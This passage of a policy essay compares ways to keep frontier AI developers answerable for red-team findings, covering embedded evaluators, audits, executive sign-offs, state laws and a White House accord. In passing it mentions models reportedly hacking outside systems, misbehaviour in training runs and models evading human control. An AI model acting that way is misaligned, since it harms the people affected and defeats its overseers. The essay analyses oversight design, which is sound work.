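| Access like a senior employee's | Similar tools to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models and records; no Slack |

Anthropic's October terms are closer than OpenAI's to what the letter asked for on access and redaction. OpenAI has embedded a wider range of organisations, and Transluce can communicate directly with the board committee, as the signatories asked. The worst departure from the letter is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because some of the dangers that led evaluators to ask for embedding arise before a model is released.

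Delay is easier to justify, since a company may need a few weeks to close a security hole before anyone describes it. But waiting until after a launch could make a warning useless, so the letter's demand for a time limit matters. Anthropic's promise not to veto a report would mean little if the company could postpone one indefinitely.

Neither arrangement prevents developers from picking their evaluators, as the change in Gujarat prevented factories from picking their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can choose others next time. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI for a fuller assessment in early 2027, so even without a fee, it could lose that opportunity if OpenAI chose another evaluator.

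### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an outside assessment of a developer need to know how strong a conclusion it can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published the paper in January 2026 with a large group of co-authors. The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor working at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company is careless.

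At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of existing practice and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of advanced models. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the risks of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommended that the most advanced developers aim for this level soon.

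The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth level, auditors could be sure the company hadn't deceived them about anything important. To do this, they would have to know, for example, that no hidden computers were running an undisclosed model.

METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards the second level, while Transluce's pilot is narrower. In both cases the developer still supplies most of the evidence. If Anthropic hid a bad test result well enough, METR might never learn about it.

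The paper also proposes that audit conclusions expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true. An audit of the medical chatbot would lapse if the developer retrained the chatbot or switched off its drug filter. The developer could then no longer advertise last month's result without commissioning new work. Other proposals, such as waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers and an official body to audit the auditors, address the evaluators' incentives.

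### Protecting testers who bring bad news

Outsiders who test a model without the developer's invitation may break its terms of service, lose their accounts and face legal threats. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime and lets victims sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether testing a model for bad medical advice counts as "security" research.

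*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Unlike the liability shields that some developers want, these would protect the person who looks for a flaw rather than the company that released the system. Protection would depend on following established good practice. For a red team, that might mean leaving customers' data alone and warning the developer before publishing a dangerous jailbreak.

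According to the paper, such protection should not create a "liability gap". A tester shouldn't face a lawsuit for proving that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about blood thinners. But if a testing firm falsely told a hospital that it had checked for this problem, an injured patient should still be able to sue the firm. A law that covered everything done in the name of testing would protect both the tester and the firm.

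Legal protection doesn't guarantee an evaluator funding or access. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator the next year, and retaliation would be hard to prove. That is why the Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for secure funding as well as protection from lawsuits. Guaranteed access for a fixed period would also help, especially if the developer had to give public reasons for ending it early.

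### When a trusted evaluator gives cover

SE Gyges thinks that embedding METR could do more harm than good. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some METR staff from dealing with Anthropic.

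Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change. If people think METR has similar power, they may worry less about Anthropic than they should.

In its November reports, METR told the public about the redactions and questioned both Anthropic's wording and its judgment about the warning threshold. This is evidence that METR isn't merely a friend of the company, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority. Honest criticism can even give a developer more cover, since tolerating it makes the developer look trustworthy whether or not the criticism changes anything.

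Developers want evaluators to make them look trustworthy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards among the reasons for inviting outside experts. In the experiments on advice, even an adviser with a reason to please the decision maker gave them some protection from blame. An adviser with no such reason would probably give more.

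Some of this protection is fair, as it was for the school head who relied on a good engineer. But the developer doesn't deserve protection for things the evaluators didn't examine, or if it keeps using their name after ignoring their advice.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a related objection in its title. METR had extraordinary access to Anthropic, yet it reported that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. An announcement that six evaluators have laptops and desks describes only how they might learn something about safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

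### What independence does to blame

If an independent evaluator had found the medical chatbot's flaw and published a report on it before the launch, any journalist could have quoted the report beside the developer's claim that experts had tested the chatbot. The woman taking warfarin would also have known what to ask the developer without waiting for a court to order the release of its emails.

Independence can also increase a tester's responsibility. An evaluator that chooses its own questions and has plenty of time can't blame a narrow scope if it overlooks an obvious danger. METR would deserve some blame for carelessly missing serious misbehaviour in the training run it is examining at OpenAI, but none for misbehaviour in runs that OpenAI didn't let it see. OpenAI would still have to defend its choice of run and what it did with METR's findings.

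An independent report doesn't force the developer to respond, and the Belfer Center study found few documented responses to serious findings. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could disconnect a factory's electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think the factories polluted less because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. If the auditors had sent their honest readings only to the factory owners, the owners could have ignored them.

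## Keeping the developer answerable for the release

A developer that ignores a red team's finding usually risks little until somebody gets hurt and sues. Other industries have tried to solve similar problems by requiring a specific executive to sign off on a decision, or by requiring companies to respond in writing to reported problems. AI laws and agreements have begun to adopt both requirements, and some also impose fines on developers that break their own published rules.

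### Signing for the accounts

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress in 2002, when testifying about the company's collapse, that he was not an accountant and had relied on people who were. An AI executive could easily defend a release by saying they had relied on red teamers.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer partly to make this answer harder to give. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must now sign every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read it and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses. Executives who knowingly sign a false certificate risk 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do so wilfully.

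An executive who had deliberately avoided learning about problems could use "as far as they know" as an excuse. The promise about controls limits that excuse, because it makes the executive responsible for having a system that reports bad news to senior management.

The chief executive of the company behind the medical chatbot could sign something similar before the launch: "I have read the red team's full report. The chatbot sometimes approves ibuprofen for patients on warfarin. I know of no severe finding that our system card omits, and I accept the remaining risk for the following reasons." After the woman's injury, the executive couldn't claim ignorance of the flaw. If the red team's report had been lost inside the company and the certificate hadn't mentioned it, the executive would have to explain why the company's reporting system lost it.

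It is hard to tell whether signatures make accounts more honest, because the Act introduced several reforms at once. Economists have studied a separate 2002 order that made the heads of more than 900 large companies swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found that share prices barely reacted. Beverly Hirtle studied only banks and found that their share prices rose when the executives signed. Both studies measured investors' reactions, which are only indirect evidence about honesty.

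Prosecutors have also struggled to use the certificates against top executives. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive they charged under the Act. He said his subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Civil cases require a lower standard of proof, and in 2009 a civil judge in Alabama held Scrushy responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

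Many chief executives now ask the managers below them to sign internal certificates before signing their own. This is a sensible way to collect information, but it can shift responsibility back down the company. At an AI developer, the head of the red team might have to sign a statement that no severe finding was unresolved, and the chief executive could later blame them. The chief executive's certificate should therefore include reasons for going ahead with the release, which a tester's signature can't provide.

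### Britain's named bankers

British bankers gave answers like Skilling's after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had pleaded ignorance or blamed collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each bank must divide its main responsibilities among named managers approved by regulators. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

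Parliament intended to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this plan before the regime began. Regulators therefore have to prove that a manager failed to take them. This is fairer to a careful manager who kept poor records, but it makes cases harder to bring.

One case is especially relevant to companies that rely on outside testers. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB had outsourced much of the work to a sister company. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly and had enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Under a similar rule, an AI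 executive who accepted a testing firm's clean report without asking what it covered could face a fine even if the firm had made the mistake.

The evidence about the regime's wider effects is encouraging but weak. Nearly all the firms the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed for a 2020 evaluation reported that the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found in 2019 that many banks struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Fines against individual senior managers have been rare, which might mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators struggle to prove their cases.

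A company could also name somebody who has no real power. A "head of AI safety" who can't delay a launch would be a moral crumple zone. British regulators can refuse to approve an unsuitable candidate. An AI regulator would need a similar power, and it should check whether the candidate has ever been able to stop a launch.

### Names in Europe's code and in the developers' own rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a weaker version of this idea. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to allocating responsibility for "systemic" risks, the largest dangers from the most advanced models. Executives who run activities such as research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. An executive who doesn't run such activities supports and monitors how those risks are managed. A board committee or independent body oversees this work,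 and someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that it is adequate. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Under this arrangement, a red team can supply evidence or assurance, but the executive who wants to launch the model is still accountable for the risk. That seems right, because this executive gains most from taking the risk and is well placed to reduce it.

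Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify accepting the remaining risk, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed, including any role outsiders played. If testers' views were decisive, the developer has to say so in the report, before anything goes wrong.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the EU's AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company, not the executive, pays the fine. The public may see only a summary of the model report. A company could also formally satisfy the commitment by sharing ownership of a risk among so many executives that none of them feels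 responsible for it. Nobody has yet measured what the commitment changes.

Anthropic's own framework gives the final decision to the holders of two named posts, while OpenAI's refers more loosely to company leadership. It is easier to ask two identifiable officers for their reasons than an unspecified leadership group. But a developer can rewrite its own rules, and a rule about who decides doesn't oblige that person to respond to any particular red-team finding.

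### A reply within 90 days

The Belfer Center study found that AI developers rarely document a response to serious findings. The US Secretary of Transportation, by contrast, must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. The Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse, and must give a timetable for whatever it will do and reasons for whatever it won't. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply, and the Board rates whether the response is acceptable.

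The duty to reply falls on the government department that regulates transport. Airlines and manufacturers also receive recommendations, but this law doesn't oblige them to reply. Applying the rule to AI developers would therefore extend it from a public official to private companies.

The Board reports that recipients have acted favourably on roughly four in five of its recommendations. That doesn't prove the deadline works, since the Board may avoid recommending things it knows nobody will accept. Recipients can also reply on time and then delay for decades. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the Board began recommending automatic systems to stop trains before they crash. Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. The written record let people see who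 had known about the remedy and for how long, though it couldn't make anyone act.

For AI, 90 days would often be too long. Some outside evaluators have had a model for only a few days before its launch, so a reply could arrive after millions of people had begun using it. A rule could require developers to answer severe findings before release and the rest within 90 days. The reply about warfarin might read: "We accept this finding in part. Version 5 will refuse questions about blood thinners from 1 March. Until then we will keep the feature on, because most answers about medicines are correct." The testers could check whether version 5 refuses those questions, and a doctor could dispute the reason for keeping the feature on.

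If a finding is too dangerous to publish, the developer could send its full reply only to the tester and a regulator. Testers should also assign the severity rating, since a developer that rated the findings itself could avoid the early deadline by calling them all moderate.

### What inspectors do when the reply is poor

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The procedures they recommend would cover access, repair and verification as well as responses. The transport rule mainly covers responses, but regulators elsewhere go further.

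An inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration who finds bad conditions at a food or drug factory gives the company a written list of them. If the company replies within 15 business days, the agency considers the reply before deciding whether to send a public warning letter. The agency can return to check whether the company has fixed the problems, and it can ask a court to seize products or stop production. A company that breaks a safety rule at its nuclear power plant normally has to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in writing what it has done to fix the problem and when it will fully comply. The Commission keeps its own inspectors at each plant, who can check what the company reports.

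These inspectors can check a repair, which an AI evaluator often can't do. An evaluator that reported the warfarin flaw might lose access to the chatbot's unreleased versions a week later. If the developer then announced a fix, the evaluator could test it only as an ordinary customer.

Bank supervision shows that the system can fail even when officials have all these powers. Examiners at the US Federal Reserve give banks written lists of problems that need attention. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 such findings open, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank's managers were responsible for leaving the problems unsolved, and the supervisors were responsible for allowing them to do so. A rule for AI would need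 an automatic consequence, such as a ban on releasing the next model until the developer has adequately answered any severe findings about the last one.

### Three American states

No American law yet imposes such a ban, but three states have made some developers' safety promises enforceable. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will take effect the same day, but its most important duties start a year later.

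Most of the duties in all three laws apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or within 24 hours in all three if people are in immediate danger (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

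The most useful rule for red teaming lets a state's attorney general seek a fine when a company breaks its own framework. If a company promises in its framework that testers will examine the final version of every model, then skips this to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, even if the testers never complained.

But the company writes the framework, and under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it has 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and a justification. It could cut its promised testing from six weeks to one, release a model, and explain the change afterwards. The RAISE Act and the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) both state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Yet New York and Illinois fine companies for failing to publish documents, making false statements, not reporting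 incidents and breaking their own frameworks, and a company can be careless without doing any of these things.

The fines are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut New York's planned maximum penalties by 90 per cent, which leaves a limit of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for any later one. Illinois has the same limits. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so bad publicity may worry such companies more.

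The medical chatbot would fall outside most of this. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading human control. Thousands of patients who bled in separate incidents wouldn't count. The New York and Illinois laws might help the Portuguese-speaking patient a little, because developers must list the languages each model supports. If the list included Portuguese and the testing summary mentioned only English, she could see that the developer claimed to support Portuguese without reporting any tests in it.

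Large developers must also give New York and Illinois the names of three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving official questions. This requirement doesn't identify who decided on the release, since the person receiving the questions may have had nothing to do with it.

Employees who test models get more legal protection than outside testers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text prepared before final passage, requires a company to give employees who work on the risk of critical incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. These rules come close to giving employees a right to a reply,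 which an outside red team that reported the same danger would not have. In California, employees who suffer retaliation can also sue the company, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### When an audit misses something

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the rules about frameworks and transparency. Neither the company nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work in the company's offices. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

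Suppose an audit in 2028 concludes that the chatbot's developer has complied. The framework promised that the red team would test the final model, but the team never did, and the auditor failed to notice. The model then helps someone build a weapon.

The Act contains no exemption for companies with a clean audit, so the developer can still be fined for breaking its framework. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, but the Act sets no penalty for signing a careless one. Victims can't sue the developer or the auditor under the Act. They would have to use other laws, such as those on negligence or fraud, which the Act leaves in place.

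The clean audit might help the developer defend an announcement that it had followed its framework, because the ban on false or misleading statements doesn't apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer could say it had trusted the auditor. Like the school head who relied on an engineer, it would have a decent excuse unless its own managers knew about the skipped test. But that wouldn't excuse the broken promise itself.

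California and New York do not require audits. If an outside evaluator overlooks a danger in those states, the developer still has to follow its framework, describe its testing truthfully and report any critical incident. Under New York's RAISE Act, only developers can be fined, and evaluators have no duty to search carefully. The act also preserves a developer's freedom to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This doesn't strengthen the argument, though it will sometimes be true, for instance when a criminal has stolen the model. So a developer can comply fully with the act and still try to blame its testers in court.

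An accurate audit could also be of little use. If a framework requires only a week of testing in English, the auditor may correctly report that the developer complied. The Illinois law could expose a deeper problem because it requires auditors to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry them out. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether these people have enough authority and resources. A good auditor would also ask what happened the last time one of them objected to a launch.

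The law firm also expects a shortage of auditors, since accountants may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may never have conducted an audit. There will be no evidence of the audits' quality until the first ones appear.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a joint commitment on safety with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes their statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

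Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that each company promised to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
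4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

As written, this is a stronger duty than having to reply, because the companies promised to fix the problems, not just comment on them. The board committee could be valuable too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could spot a danger, and a committee that heard from them directly might have asked the executives for an explanation.

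But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The personal signatures resemble those on company accounts, but an executive who signs accounts vouches for particular figures and can go to prison for lying about them. The executives at the White House promised to set up a process, and none vouched for a particular model.

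The accord originally had no deadlines. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the government's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December the companies agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

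The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. This could help if the auditors push for stricter standards, but an auditor that helps write the standards will then check its own work. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could truthfully announce in January that it had an external auditor, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

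Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to make the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on such a narrow scope that customers mistook a limited result for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work would probably bring it customers, but the criticism is sound. The Illinois law at least prohibits financial ties and payment by results, which suggests that the companies could have agreed on a basic definition.

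If an auditor under the accord misses a danger, the developer answers to its own board, and perhaps to a president who has said he prefers self-policing. The signatories did agree in writing that each company is responsible for safety. That commitment has no legal force, but a company that signed it would find it awkward to blame the auditor.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it keeps with the developer | Who can enforce it | How a company could hollow it out |
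|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate, as under Sarbanes-Oxley | Two executives answer for what they knew and for the system meant to inform them | Regulators and prosecutors | Have junior staff sign first, then blame them |
| Senior Managers Regime | A named manager must take reasonable steps, even when a contractor does the work | British financial regulators | Name someone with little power |
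| EU code of practice | Executives who run research or products own the risks | European Commission, against the company | Share ownership among many executives |
| Developers' own sign-off rules | Senior officers make the release decision | The company, or a state if the rule is in a published framework | Rewrite the rule |
| Written reply within 90 days | Reasons for accepting or refusing each finding | Mostly public pressure | Reply politely and delay |
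| Inspection with follow-up | A duty to fix the problem and let someone check | A regulator that can restrict the business | Leave findings open for years |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A duty to follow its own framework and describe it truthfully | State attorneys general | Promise very little |
| SB 315 | The same duty, even after a clean audit | Illinois attorney general | Pass an audit of a weak framework |
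| White House accord | A promise to run controls and fix problems | Nobody outside the company | Choose a lenient auditor and set no finishing date |
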